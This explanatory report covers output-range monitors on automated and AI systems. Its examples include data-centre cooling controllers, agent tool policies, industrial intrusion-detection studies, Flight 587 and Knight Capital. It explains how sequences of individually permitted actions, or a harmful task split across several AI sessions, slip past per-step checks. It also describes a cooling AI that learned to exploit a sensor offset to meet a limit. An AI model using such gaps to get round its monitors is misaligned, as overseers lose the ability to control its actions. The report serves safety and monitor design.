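# How well output-range monitors catch harmful actions that stay in bounds

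## What is an output-range monitor?

An output-range monitor compares each output of an automated system with set limits, and raises an alarm or blocks the output if it falls outside them. The output may be a number, such as the temperature a cooling system aims for, or an action, such as a refund that a software agent is about to pay. Waterworks, chemical plants, aircraft and data centres use these monitors, and companies that deploy AI agents have begun to apply them to the agents' actions. A system's envelope is the full set of limits within which engineers allow it to operate.

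An output-range monitor is suited to catching gross errors, such as a valve command of 400 percent. Its known weakness is the in-range sequence, a series of actions that can each pass the check but still do damage together. Most of the evidence on how much this matters in practice comes from industrial process control, where researchers have attacked real and simulated plants and watched which alarms went off.

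### The control loop

The operators of a water tank two metres deep might want to keep the level between 0.5 and 1.5 metres, using a valve that lets water in and a pump that takes it out. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) divides a system like this into a process, sensors, a controller and actuators. The process is the water in the tank. A sensor measures the level and sends a reading to the controller, a small computer. The controller compares the reading with the level the operators want and issues a command, such as "open the valve to 60 percent". The actuator is the motor that turns the valve. The level changes, the sensor sends a new reading, and the loop repeats.

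The monitor sits beside this loop and receives only the sensor readings and the controller's commands. This limit matters because Urbina and colleagues identify three places where an attacker can create a mismatch between the data and reality: the reading can differ from the true level, the valve can do something other than what the command ordered, and the controller can issue commands that don't follow from its readings. If the sensor reports 1.0 metre, a range check on the level passes it, even if the tank is overflowing.

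When an AI model replaces the controller, the structure of the loop stays the same. The model reads the sensors and issues commands, and the monitor checks those commands.

### Range, rate and plausibility

The simplest check is a fixed range. For the tank, the range is 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1.5, where y is the reading in metres, so a reading of 1.7 fails.

A rate check limits how fast a value may change from one step to the next. Suppose the valve, fully open, adds two centimetres of water a minute, and the pump removes one. The level can never rise by more than two centimetres a minute, so a limit of three leaves some room for sensor noise. If the reading jumps from 0.9 to 1.3 metres within a minute, both values are in range, but no valve setting could have caused the jump, so something is probably wrong with the sensor or the signal.

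A plausibility check tests whether a value fits other signals or a model of the system. With the valve fully open and the pump running, the level should rise ten centimetres in ten minutes. If the reading stays at 1.0 metre throughout, it passes the range check, and it passes the rate check because it isn't changing, but it fails the plausibility check. Urbina and colleagues give nearly the same example, in which the water doesn't rise after the intake valve opens and the fault may lie with the control, the actuator or the sensor. The gap between the observed value and the one the model predicts is called the residual, which here is ten centimetres. Someone has to derive the model from the physics of the plant or fit it to past data, so this check takes more work to set up than a pair of limits.

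A stateless test checks only the current step, while a stateful test also uses information from earlier steps, for instance by adding up small residuals until the sum crosses a threshold.

The fixed range check is stateless. The rate check is a borderline case because it has to remember one earlier reading. A plausibility check can be stateless, sounding an alarm whenever a single residual is large, or it can keep a record and react to residuals that are small but persistent.

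### Raising an alarm or stopping the action

Some monitors only raise an alarm. If the controller orders the valve to open to 95 percent when the limit is 80, a light comes on in the control room, but the valve still opens to 95 percent and stays there until a person steps in. Other monitors intercept the command. A blocking monitor rejects it and leaves the valve where it was, while a clipping monitor replaces it with the nearest allowed value, 80 percent. Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether pilots should be able to override such limits. The flight computers of an Airbus A320 ignore the part of a pilot's command that would take the plane past its stalling angle, while a Boeing 777 lets the crew exceed a limit by applying extra force to the controls.

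Blocking an action is faster than waiting for a person, which matters when damage takes seconds. It also makes the monitor's mistakes more harmful. A needless block can halt a plant or prevent the one action that would have helped, while a needless alarm only wastes an operator's attention. In 2018 and 2019, an automatic flight protection system wrongly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and 346 people died.

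### Limits on the command and limits on the state

A monitor can limit a command, such as how far the valve may open, or the resulting state, such as the water level. People easily confuse the two, but a monitor can guarantee much more about the command than about the state.

The monitor can enforce a command limit with certainty because it checks each command before it is carried out. The water level, however, depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose the valve may open anywhere between 20 and 80 percent. At 80 percent, the inflow adds 1.6 centimetres a minute and the pump removes 1, so the level rises by 0.6 centimetres a minute. A tank that starts at 1.0 metre passes the 1.5-metre mark after about 83 minutes, even though every command stayed within its limit. To prevent the overflow, the monitor must either check the level itself, which triggers a response only once the water is already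 high, or predict how the present command will change the level.

### An AI in charge of cooling

Google's data-centre cooling is probably the best-documented case of range checks around an AI controller. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which human operators applied. Two years later they let it act directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the AI took a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes and used neural networks to predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The AI then picked the actions with the lowest predicted consumption that also met a set of safety constraints.

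Each choice was checked twice, first against a list of constraints written by the data-centre operators. After the instruction arrived at the building, the local control system checked it against its own limits. If the AI broke the constraints anyway, control fell back automatically to a neutral state, and operators could switch to the ordinary rule-based controls at any time. Google also kept the AI in a deliberately narrow operating range, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some possible savings for safety. The system still cut energy use for cooling by around 30 percent on average.

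*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a later version of the controller in more detail. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues worked with the building-controls company Trane Technologies to adapt the controller to two sites outside Google, a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. In reinforcement learning, the controller improves by trial and feedback, here with energy use as the score. The facility managers' requirements became 59 constraints on the controller's actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. At one site, for example, the controller could set a chiller anywhere from 40 to 52 degrees Fahrenheit and the condenser pumps from 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute.

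The controller never broke the 59 action constraints, because it discarded any candidate action that would. The team couldn't guarantee that the 24 constraints on readings would hold, because weather also affects the readings and some actions have long-lasting effects. For these, ten neural networks predicted each reading, and the controller kept an action only if the average prediction, plus a margin based on the spread of the predictions, stayed within the limit. The building's management system then ran safety checks and could modify the action before it reached the equipment. If a violation exceeded a tolerable amount, AI control switched off until a person switched it back on.

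One requirement couldn't be checked one step at a time. To protect the chillers, the controller was not to turn them on and off more than once every two hours, and nobody can tell from a single "off" command whether it breaks that rule. The team stopped letting the learned model set the number of running chillers and used hand-written rules instead.

Another episode shows how much a state limit depends on its sensor's accuracy. The supply water had an upper limit of 45 degrees, and the sensor inside a chiller read two degrees higher than the one in the supply pipe. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47, which brought the supply reading to exactly 45. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements the AI discovered, and it may well have been one. But the limit applied to the sensor reading, so if the supply sensor had been the miscalibrated one, the same behaviour would have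 sent out water at 47 degrees and still passed every check.

The controller saved 9 percent of energy at one site and 13 percent at the other, and it stayed within the constraints on readings about as often as Trane's conventional program did. This is decent evidence that an AI can work within set limits, but weaker evidence about the monitor, because neither Google team reports how many harmful settings the limits stopped.

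Some later work has been more cautious. Meta trained its own cooling controller in a simulator because a policy learned on the live system might breach service requirements or even thermal safety, according to Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the evidence from commercial buildings consists of two field experiments, with no broad and lasting rollout. Still, Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) reports that operators are increasingly turning to AI, though it cautions that the savings they report aren't always comparable. In *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, Benitez (2026) describes guardrails at the data-centre company Equinix that keep an AI's airflow recommendations within safe operating parameters.

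### Official guidance for industrial AI

Governments now recommend limits of this sort. On 3 December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance on using AI in the computers that run physical equipment such as dams, power plants and water treatment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) led the writing. The guidance recommends error-checking to keep the outputs of AI agents within expected bounds. It also tells operators to establish safe operating bounds for devices, and to set thresholds at which a plant stops using the AI and returns to conventional control.

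In their guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC write that safety thresholds can shift "from setpoints to anomaly detection of increasingly sophisticated faults" as an operator's processes mature. In this report's terms, that is a move from range checks towards plausibility checks. The agencies also caution against relying on a person to catch what the software misses. Where an AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before the operators notice, so the agencies suggest building in points at which a crossed threshold or a second sensor brings a human into the decision. They warn that needless alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

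All of this advice is voluntary. It describes what a careful operator should have in place but includes no test results showing how much harm a given set of bounds would prevent.

### Limits on AI agents

An AI agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things like send a payment, run a command or query a database. Each call has arguments, such as the amount of the payment, and a monitor can check an argument just as it checks a valve setting. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made a service of this kind generally available on 3 March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each request from an agent to a tool and allows or denies it based on written policies.

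AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses the example of a tool that pays refunds. Only a user named John may use it, and the stated requirement is a refund of $500 or less, but the code permits only amounts below $500. Because the system denies anything that no policy permits, it would refuse a refund of exactly $500, so even a one-line limit can differ slightly from what its author meant. The rule is also stateless, so it checks the user, the tool and the amount in the current request, but not how much John has already refunded that day.

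Caps on an agent's overall consumption keep a running total. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, lets a tester limit the time, messages, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or money that an agent uses on a task. One example in UK AISI's *Setting Limits* allows three minutes for each command and fifteen minutes for the whole task, so only the second limit adds up time across commands. Another example ends the run once the agent has spent two dollars. Docker's *Budget*, a page of instructions from the software company, describes similar caps for agents in everyday use, though a run has no cap unless the developer sets one.

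These caps exist mainly to stop an agent that is stuck or wasteful. Cost is a poor measure of harm, since an agent can delete a database with one very cheap call.

### The case for range checks

A range check needs only two comparisons per value, with no training data or model of the plant, so it can run on every output without slowing the system. It is also easy to understand. An operator can read the limit, argue about it and change it, and can see why the check tripped. Docker's budgets, for instance, stop a run with a message that shows the exact limit it crossed.

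For AI systems, the main attraction is that the check doesn't depend on how the system arrived at its output. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that language models and other deep-learning systems are often opaque, which makes their decisions hard to audit. A limit on the valve needs no such audit, and it applies in the same way whether the controller is a neural network, a rule-based program or a human operator. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* likewise argues that a policy outside an agent's code applies however the developer built the agent, and is harder to bypass by manipulating the agent.

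Despite that independence, the guarantee covers only the limits that somebody thought to write down. The facility managers who worked with Luo and colleagues could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but found it very difficult to list every constraint in advance. Some of the limits they wrote were too tight, and both the AI and the conventional controller broke them. Others conflicted, so at times no action passed every check. The AI then handed control back to the conventional controller, and engineers had to work out with Trane which limits the building really needed.

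## How many attacks do simple range checks catch?

Engineers can write limits by hand or have a program learn them from a record of normal operation. In *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022) built a range check with learned limits and tested it by itself on recordings of attacks against four industrial test systems. It caught 86 percent of the attacks on one system and 8 percent on another.

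The team reviewed 70 published attack detectors for industrial plants and found that 63 percent used artificial neural networks. A few detectors included an out-of-bounds test as one component, but as far as the team could tell, nobody had measured how well such a test works on its own.

### The four recordings

Wolsing's doctoral dissertation, *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (2026), returns to the same checks and describes three of the four systems in detail. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a scaled-down treatment plant in Singapore with six stages and 51 sensors and actuators that report once a second. Researchers recorded it for eleven days, first in normal operation and then under 36 attacks. In one attack they forced an inlet valve open so that too much water ran into a tank, and in another they switched on a backup pump alongside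 the main one.

WADI, a water distribution network from the same research centre, has 127 measurement points, and its recording contains 14 attacks over two days. HAI links a boiler, a turbine and a pumped-water store through a simulated power grid. It has 79 signals and 50 attacks, some of which hit several signals at once.

The remaining system, WDT, is another water distribution testbed. Its recording includes attacks on the computer network as well as on the flow of water, which greatly affects the results. The published percentages imply that the recording contains 51 attacks.

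### Learning the limits

The program saw only normal operation during training, so it had no examples of attacks to learn from. For each signal it noted the lowest and highest value, and then moved both limits outwards by half the distance between them:

lower limit = min − (max − min) / 2

upper limit = max + (max − min) / 2

Suppose the water level in a tank stays between 500 and 800 millimetres during training. Adding half of that 300-millimetre range to each end sets the limits at 350 and 950, which doubles the width of the range to 600. A reading of 960 would raise an alarm but 940 would not, even though the water never rose above 800 in normal operation.

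Wolsing and colleagues added this margin because sensors are noisy and a training record may not contain every normal value. They used the same margin for every signal, a choice they call "highly opportunistic". The resulting limits are based on what the plant usually does rather than on what is safe. If the tank in the example overflows at 900 millimetres, the check won't react until the level is 50 millimetres above that.

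The formula also has odd effects on equipment with only a few settings. A valve that reports its position as 0, 1 or 2 gets limits of −1 and 3, so no position can trip the check. A backup pump that never ran during training gets a range of zero width, which is still zero when doubled, so the check goes off as soon as the pump starts.

For SWaT, the team also dropped roughly the first 22 hours of training data, when the plant was still stabilizing after startup, and left out seven of the 51 signals because they didn't keep to the patterns seen in training. Other researchers who use SWaT often do the same. But leaving out the seven signals takes some hindsight, since an operator who installs a monitor today doesn't know which signals will drift next week. Wolsing and colleagues point out that a process expert could adjust the limits for such signals by hand. That is probably true, but the published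 false-alarm count covers only the other 44 signals.

### What each check caught

Wolsing and colleagues tested the range check alongside three other checks, training all four in the same way and with the same margin. The table shows the share of attacks each check caught, with the number of false alarms in brackets.

| Check | SWaT | WADI | WDT | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 63.9% (9) | 50.0% (4) | 7.8% (0) | 86.0% (7) |
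| Rate of change | 69.4% (64) | 50.0% (12) | 5.9% (3) | 78.0% (48) |
| Steady time | 38.9% (4) | 42.9% (2) | 17.6% (0) | 28.0% (0) |
| Histogram | 36.1% (0) | 50.0% (6) | 2.0% (0) | 28.0% (0) |
| All four together | 75.0% (23) | 64.3% (9) | 21.6% (3) | 86.0% (26) |

The range check caught 23 of the 36 attacks on SWaT, 7 of 14 on WADI and 43 of 50 on HAI. It raised nine false alarms on SWaT in a test recording of about five days, or a little under two a day. Some of these had a real cause, because the check kept going off after an attack ended while the plant's water levels settled.

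An attack counts as caught if an alarm overlaps with it at any point, however late or briefly. On HAI, the range check caught 86 percent of the attacks, but its alarm was on for only 38 percent of the time the system was under attack. The figures are therefore little help in judging how early a warning would come.

The rate check takes its limits from the steepest rise and fall in the training data. It caught two more attacks on SWaT than the range check did, but it also raised 64 false alarms. Many attacks in these recordings start with a sudden jump, which the rate check detects immediately. It often goes off again when the attack ends and the value jumps back, and the scoring counts this second alarm as false if it comes just after the attack.

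The steady-time check measures how long a signal stays at one value and raises an alarm if that time is longer or shorter than any in training. The histogram check counts how often each value occurs within a sliding window about as long as one cycle of the process. Both checks are stateful, and Wolsing and colleagues applied them only to signals with at most ten distinct values, such as valve and pump states, because a noisy water level almost never stays exactly the same.

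On WDT, the steady-time check caught nine attacks and the range check caught four, but the steady-time check did worse on the other three systems. History can help when an attacker holds a valve open for hours, because every reading shows a permitted position and passes the range check, and only the duration is unusual. However, the steady-time check ignores signals that vary continuously, so it can't detect a tank level climbing past its limit. Because it monitored far fewer signals than the range check, its worse results on the other three systems are only weak evidence against using history.

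Accepting an alarm from any of the four checks raised the number of attacks caught on SWaT from 23 to 27 and the number of false alarms from 9 to 23. On HAI, the other three checks added 19 false alarms and caught no attacks that the range check had missed.

### Comparison with complex detectors

Of the 63 publications that had tested a detector on SWaT, only eleven gave enough detail to show which attacks were caught. Their twelve detectors, most of them neural networks, caught between 13 and 32 of the 36 attacks, with an average of 25.0. The range check caught slightly fewer than this average, and the four simple checks together caught slightly more.

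The best complex detectors still caught five more attacks than the four simple checks combined. Nine attacks evaded all four simple checks, although several other papers describe four of those nine as undetectable. Only one attack evaded all twelve complex detectors.

Wolsing and colleagues also ran three complex detectors themselves on the other recordings. On HAI, the range check caught 86 percent of the attacks, while a neural network called Seq2SeqNN and a pattern-based method called PASAD each caught 4 percent. The third detector, TABOR, caught 70 percent, but it was of little use because it also raised about 75 hours of alarms when no attack was under way.

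I would expect the original developers to do better than this, as would anyone who has tried to set up another group's software.

When this team ran Seq2SeqNN, it caught 26 of the SWaT attacks, while its developers had reported 29. The team could reproduce only one of TABOR's 16 models for SWaT. Such difficulties in reproducing detectors may partly explain the large gap on HAI. A range check avoids most of them because it needs so little setup. In Wolsing's later tests, it learned its SWaT limits in 11 seconds on a single laptop core.

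### Why the results vary so much

Many of the attacks in these recordings are crude. In SWaT, Wolsing and colleagues found attacks that pushed a value well outside its usual range, froze it for hours or made it jump. They say many of the attacks are easy to detect because they aren't stealthy, but they don't consider this a flaw in the recordings, since real incidents can be just as crude. At a water plant in Florida, for example, someone raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, about a hundredfold.

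WDT is different because some of its attacks never touch the physical process. In a network scan, for example, an attacker probes which computers and devices will answer. This doesn't change the water levels or valve positions, so no check on those values could detect it. The range check's 7.8 percent therefore reflects both physical attacks that it missed and attacks that it could not have detected. Wolsing and colleagues don't report a separate figure for the physical ones. The three complex detectors also did poorly on WDT, catching between 4 and 18 percent of the attacks.

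### The 2026 results

Wolsing repeated the tests for the dissertation and got slightly better results. The range check now caught 24 of the 36 attacks on SWaT with seven false alarms, and 8 of 14 on WADI with three. On HAI it again caught 43 of 50, with three false alarms instead of seven. The four checks together still caught 27 attacks on SWaT and 9 on WADI, and they caught 44 on HAI, one more than before.

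The false-alarm counts are lower partly because the scoring changed. Wolsing counted an alarm as false only if it came more than 60 seconds from an attack. This affected the rate check most, cutting its false alarms on HAI from 48 to 1. In another experiment, Wolsing made each range-check alarm last a minute longer. This joined up many of the stray alarms around attacks and cut the false alarms on SWaT from seven to two, so most of the range check's false alarms came when an attack had just disturbed the plant.

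The dissertation replaces WDT with BATADAL, a simulation of a town's water network that gives hourly readings and includes 14 attacks. The range check caught six without a false alarm. The steady-time check caught nine with one false alarm, so it has now beaten the range check on two of the five systems. All four checks together caught ten.

### The margin and the choice of signals

Wolsing also tested how much the SWaT result depends on the margin by multiplying the margin by each of 10,000 random factors between 0 and 5. The test used the F1 score, which combines the share of attack time that a check flags with the share of its alarm time that belongs to an attack. A perfect score is 1. The range check scored 0.78 with the original margin. Its score dropped sharply for factors below 0.6 and barely changed above that.

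In the tank example, a factor of 0.6 gives limits of 410 and 890 millimetres, and a factor of 5 gives −250 and 1,550. A range check that wide would be useless for most purposes, yet it scored about as well on SWaT as the original. Either the attacks that dominate the score push values very far out of range, or they involve equipment that never moved in training, so the margin is zero whatever the factor. Long attacks also count for more in this score, so a few could account for much of the result. None of these explanations is evidence that the check is good at spotting subtle deviations.

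Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested a range check with no margin, using the exact minimum and maximum from training as limits. On SWaT, the check flagged 98 percent of the moments under attack, but only 13 percent of the moments it flagged belonged to an attack. Its F1 score was 0.23, compared with 0.22 for random guessing. On WADI, the check scored 0.10 with all 127 signals, no better than guessing, and 0.47 with a subset of 112 signals that some earlier papers had chosen.

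These scores are far below the dissertation's 0.78, although both tests applied the same basic idea to SWaT. The set-ups differ in the margin and in the signals they include, and it's hard to say how much each difference contributes to the gap. The WADI result suggests that a few problematic signals can make a range check useless by keeping it in alarm nearly all the time. Sarfraz and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark because it is flawed and unreliable.

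### Gross deviations and in-range sequences

The results are encouraging for gross deviations. In plants that repeat the same cycles, a range check with a wide margin caught at least half of the attacks on three of the four original systems and rarely raised false alarms. Wolsing mentions a real attack of this kind on a water facility in Texas, which left tanks overflowing for up to 45 minutes before anyone detected it.

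This success may depend on that repetition. Wolsing and colleagues argue that simple checks work in industry because physical processes are predictable, and that this doesn't hold for ordinary computer networks. Sarfraz and colleagues tried their range check on data from 28 computer servers, where it scored 0.13, against 0.08 for random guessing. They again used no margin, so the result is inconclusive, but it gives little reason to expect the industrial figures to carry over to software.

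The range check caught 63.9 percent of the SWaT attacks because 23 of the 36 drove at least one signal out of its widened range at some point. This figure is not the check's recall on in-range sequences, which is zero by definition because every signal stays within its limits throughout. The same monitor could have scored far lower on 36 attacks that moved the signals less.

An attack that begins with a permitted command still counts as caught if it later pushes a tank level past its limit. This may have happened several times on SWaT, since the range check correctly identified the device under attack in only 18 cases.

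Another test by Sarfraz and colleagues comes closer to measuring what a range check misses. They used four blood-pressure recordings in which other researchers had altered a short stretch, such as by adding a series of waves to one heartbeat. On three of the four, the range check did no better than a monitor that flags every reading. A method that compared each run of five readings with runs from normal data scored between 0.79 and 0.97 on the same recordings. These results show that a pattern can be clearly abnormal while almost every value in it looks fine. The scores aren't a detection rate for harmful sequences, because the alterations were artificial and harmed nobody.

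## How can in-range steps add up to harm?

A range check passes every sequence of in-range steps by definition. Such a sequence can still be harmful, because a step that is safe once may not be safe 150 times in a row or straight after some other step.

Call the set of allowed steps A. A sequence of n steps passes a per-step check when

a₁ ∈ A, a₂ ∈ A, …, aₙ ∈ A

where a₁ is the first step, a₂ is the second, and ∈ means "belongs to". Nothing in this condition connects one step to another, so the check passes allowed steps in any order and with any number of repeats. If even one of these sequences is harmful, the check fails on that sequence, although it is working exactly as its designers intended.

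Suppose a tank is smaller and fills faster than the earlier one, with its rim at 1.1 metres and the water at 0.8 metres. If the valve limits let the level rise by 2 millimetres a second, the water reaches the rim after 150 seconds. A controller that repeats its command every second sends 150 commands in that time, and the monitor allows all of them. A rate check on the level wouldn't help, since 2 millimetres a second is a normal filling speed.

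Tighter limits on the inflow only delay an overflow. At 1 millimetre a second, the tank overflows after 300 seconds instead of 150. Only a limit of zero net inflow rules out an overflow permanently, and then nobody can refill the tank. Similarly, engineers can make other per-step checks safe by allowing fewer steps, but they lose steps that are usually useful.

A limit of 1.0 metre on the water level works much better, because the alarm sounds after 100 seconds and leaves 50 seconds to close the valve. The level causes the harm, and each reading reflects the effect of every earlier command.

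A per-step check is also enough if the system returns to its starting condition between steps. If the tank drained back to 0.8 metres after each command, the 150th command would be as safe as the first. Engineers who test steps one at a time assume this. They can rarely test every sequence instead. A valve with ten permitted settings needs ten single-step tests, but there are 10¹⁵⁰ possible sequences of 150 commands.

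The argument proves that a harmful sequence can pass the monitor, but not that one will occur. A working controller closes the valve as the tank fills, so the overflow may never happen.

### Four kinds of in-range harm

The overflowing tank is a case of accumulation, in which each step adds a small amount in the same direction. Under AWS's refund limit, a hundred refunds of $400 would all pass and together cost $40,000.

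Timing can also make harmless steps harmful. Two people standing on either side of a swing can send it higher and higher with light pushes if they take turns and push at the right moments. Their pushes go in opposite directions and roughly cancel out, so a running total wouldn't reveal the danger as it would if small steps accumulated in one direction.

In other cases, values on several channels are safe separately but dangerous together, so harm doesn't require a long sequence of steps. For example, an operator is allowed to open a tank's inlet valve fully and to switch off the pump that drains it, but doing both at once fills the tank as fast as possible. Similarly, someone can split a harmful task among several AI sessions that each look harmless.

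The same command can also be routine in one state and dangerous in another. Opening the valve to 80 percent is fine when the tank is half empty, but not when the water is a centimetre below the rim.

Real accidents often involve more than one of these patterns. Accumulation and alternation both change the state of the system until a step that was safe at the start no longer is. Monitors that keep a history can catch some of these sequences, but what they must record depends on the kind of harm.

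### American Airlines Flight 587

On 12 November 2001, an Airbus A300-600 lost its tail fin shortly after taking off from New York and crashed into a residential area, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) concluded that the first officer, who was flying, had broken the fin by using the rudder too aggressively. The rudder is the movable panel at the back of the fin that swings the aircraft's nose left or right.

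A rudder has a stronger effect at higher speeds, so the A300-600 has a limiter that reduces the rudder's range as the aircraft speeds up. The rudder can move 30 degrees either way at up to 165 knots, 14.5 degrees at 220 knots, 9.3 degrees at 250 knots and 3.5 degrees at 395 knots or more. A movable stop blocks the pedals from going further. The limiter works like a clipping monitor whose limit depends on one part of the aircraft's state, its airspeed.

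Flight 587 had flown into the disturbed air behind a Boeing 747. The disturbance was mild, and in the NTSB's simulation it would have tilted the aircraft by about 10 degrees if the pilots had done nothing. The first officer responded with full right rudder, then left, right, left and right again within about seven seconds. The NTSB found that the first input didn't put enough load on the fin to break it, but the four that followed did.

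When the rudder swings the nose to one side, the aircraft flies slightly sideways through the air, at an angle called sideslip. The nose first overshoots, typically reaching 1.5 or 1.6 times the angle at which it would settle. While the pilot holds the rudder in place, the rudder's force on the fin partly cancels the force from the sideslip. If the pilot reverses the rudder, the two forces add up, and the nose starts to swing the other way. Repeated reversals can make each swing larger than the last.

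The investigators reconstructed the angles at three moments:

| Seconds before the fin broke | Rudder deflection | Sideslip |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 11° left | about 4° |
| 1.6 | 10.2° left | about 7° |
| 0 | 10–11° right | 11–12° |

The size of the rudder deflection hardly changed, while the sideslip nearly tripled. By the end, the load on the fin was about twice the limit load, which is the highest load designers expect in service. The rules required the fin to withstand only 1.5 times the limit load, so it was stronger than it had to be. The NTSB found that the aircraft would have straightened out by itself if the first officer had stopped moving the rudder at any point before the fin broke.

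Three months after the crash, while the investigation was still under way, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2002) warned the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that a limiter prevents a single full rudder input from overloading the structure but doesn't prevent damage from full inputs in opposite directions, one after the other. The certification rules covered only a pilot who pushes the rudder fully to one side, holds it until the sideslip settles and then lets it return to the centre. They didn't require manufacturers to consider a full deflection one way followed by a movement the other way.

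Many pilots seem to have thought the limiter protected them in both cases, taking a limit on each input as a guarantee of a safe outcome. The manager responsible for American Airlines' A300 training standards testified that pilots expect a rudder limiter to protect the aircraft's structure, or at least expect a warning if it can't.

The FAA took 21 years after the crash to close the gap in the rules with a final rule on rapid rudder reversals, according to a Flightglobal report that pilots discussed in the forum thread *FAA Belated Response to AA 587 Accident* (2023).

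### Whether the rudder stayed within its limits

Flight 587 is a perfect example of an in-range sequence if every rudder deflection stayed within the limiter's travel, but the evidence on this is slightly mixed. The NTSB describes the first officer's inputs as being at the deflection limits, and the earlier figures fit that description. The rudder reached 11 degrees left at about 240 knots, and interpolating between the published limits gives a maximum of about 11 degrees at that speed.

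On the last deflection, the rudder appears to have gone one or two degrees past its limit. When the fin broke, the aircraft was flying at about 251 knots, where the limit is a little over 9 degrees, and the reconstructed deflection was between 10 and 11. The final angles were difficult to establish because the flight recorder stored a filtered version of the rudder signal and didn't record sideslip.

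In 1997, the rudder of another A300-600, American Airlines Flight 903, went 5 degrees past its limit. The NTSB attributes the high load on the fin to this, so Flight 903 is not a case of in-range harm. The NTSB found that a rapid increase in airspeed and heavy force on the pedal had contributed. In the same letter, it states that Flight 587 involved no rapid increase in speed and that the limiter's trouble with such increases played no part in it.

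The small excess on Flight 587 may have added to the final load, but the danger came from the sideslip that the earlier inputs had built up. The accident is still strong evidence that a limit designed around one input can fail against a series of them. It is slightly weaker evidence that a series entirely within the limits would have broken the fin, although the NTSB warned that reversals could exceed the certified loads even with a limiter in effect.

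### Other gaps in the aircraft's limits

The aircraft was also within a second limit, its design manoeuvring speed of 273 knots. Control inputs can damage the structure even below that speed, although many pilots believed they could not. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004) explains why. Designers consider pitch, roll and yaw separately, and assume that the aircraft returns to steady flight after a single full input. The same assumption would make a per-step check sufficient for the tank.

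The speed limit therefore doesn't protect against repeated full inputs on one control, or against full inputs on several controls at once. In the second case, the inputs combine across channels, so the total load can exceed what the aircraft was designed for even though each control is within its own limit. An FAA handbook had told pilots that any combination of control inputs should be safe below manoeuvring speed, and the NTSB asked the FAA to correct its guidance.

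The effect of a control input depends on the state of the aircraft. In 1991, the pilot of an Airbus A310 from the German airline Interflug lost control near Moscow and pushed the rudder pedals back and forth, using about a third of their full travel. The pilot regained control and nobody was hurt. The NTSB reports that these inputs put extreme loads on the fin at high speed but not at low speed.

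A comparison of three Airbus types suggests that the rudder limit was only part of the problem. At 250 knots, the A300-600, the A310 and the older A300B2/B4 all allow up to 9.3 degrees of rudder. To reach that limit, a pilot has to push the pedal 4 inches with 125 pounds of force in the A300B2/B4, but only 1.2 inches with 32 pounds in the two newer types. Airbus's records up to February 2004 contain six flights on which an A300-600 or A310 exceeded its limit load after pilots had used the rudder, in about 16 million flight hours. The A300B2/B4 had no such events in nearly 10 million hours.

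The NTSB's analysis suggests that the heavier pedals may have made it harder to switch quickly from one side to the other. With only six events, chance or differences in pilot training could also explain some of the gap. The six include Flight 903, so the total isn't a count of in-range sequences.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

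Knight's order router took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the market. Before a new trading programme began that day, a technician forgot to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved the counter to another part of the code in 2005 and didn't retest the function. When the new programme accidentally activated it, the function kept sending orders no matter how many shares Knight had already bought or sold.

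While processing only 212 customer orders, Knight's router sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes, which produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it didn't own and would have to buy back. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would probably have let most of the orders through.

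Knight had several controls, but none of them stopped the router:

| Control | What it applied to | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on incoming orders | Orders before they reached the router | The fault was inside the router |
| Price cap, 9.5% from the best quoted price | Some customer orders and the smaller orders made from them | It didn't cover these 212, which arrived before the market opened |
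| Position limit of $2 million | An internal account that collected the unmatched trades | It had no link to the software that sent orders |
| Position monitor | Trades that had already gone through | It relied on staff to notice a problem and gave no automatic alerts |

The $2 million limit is the most interesting of these because it applied to the size of Knight's positions, which caused the harm. The unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount. At a steady pace, they would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million could have acted almost immediately. But the limit had no effect on the orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

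Human oversight was too slow to make up for this. Senior staff noticed large positions building up when the market opened, but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. In one attempted fix, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those too. The system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before trading began, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

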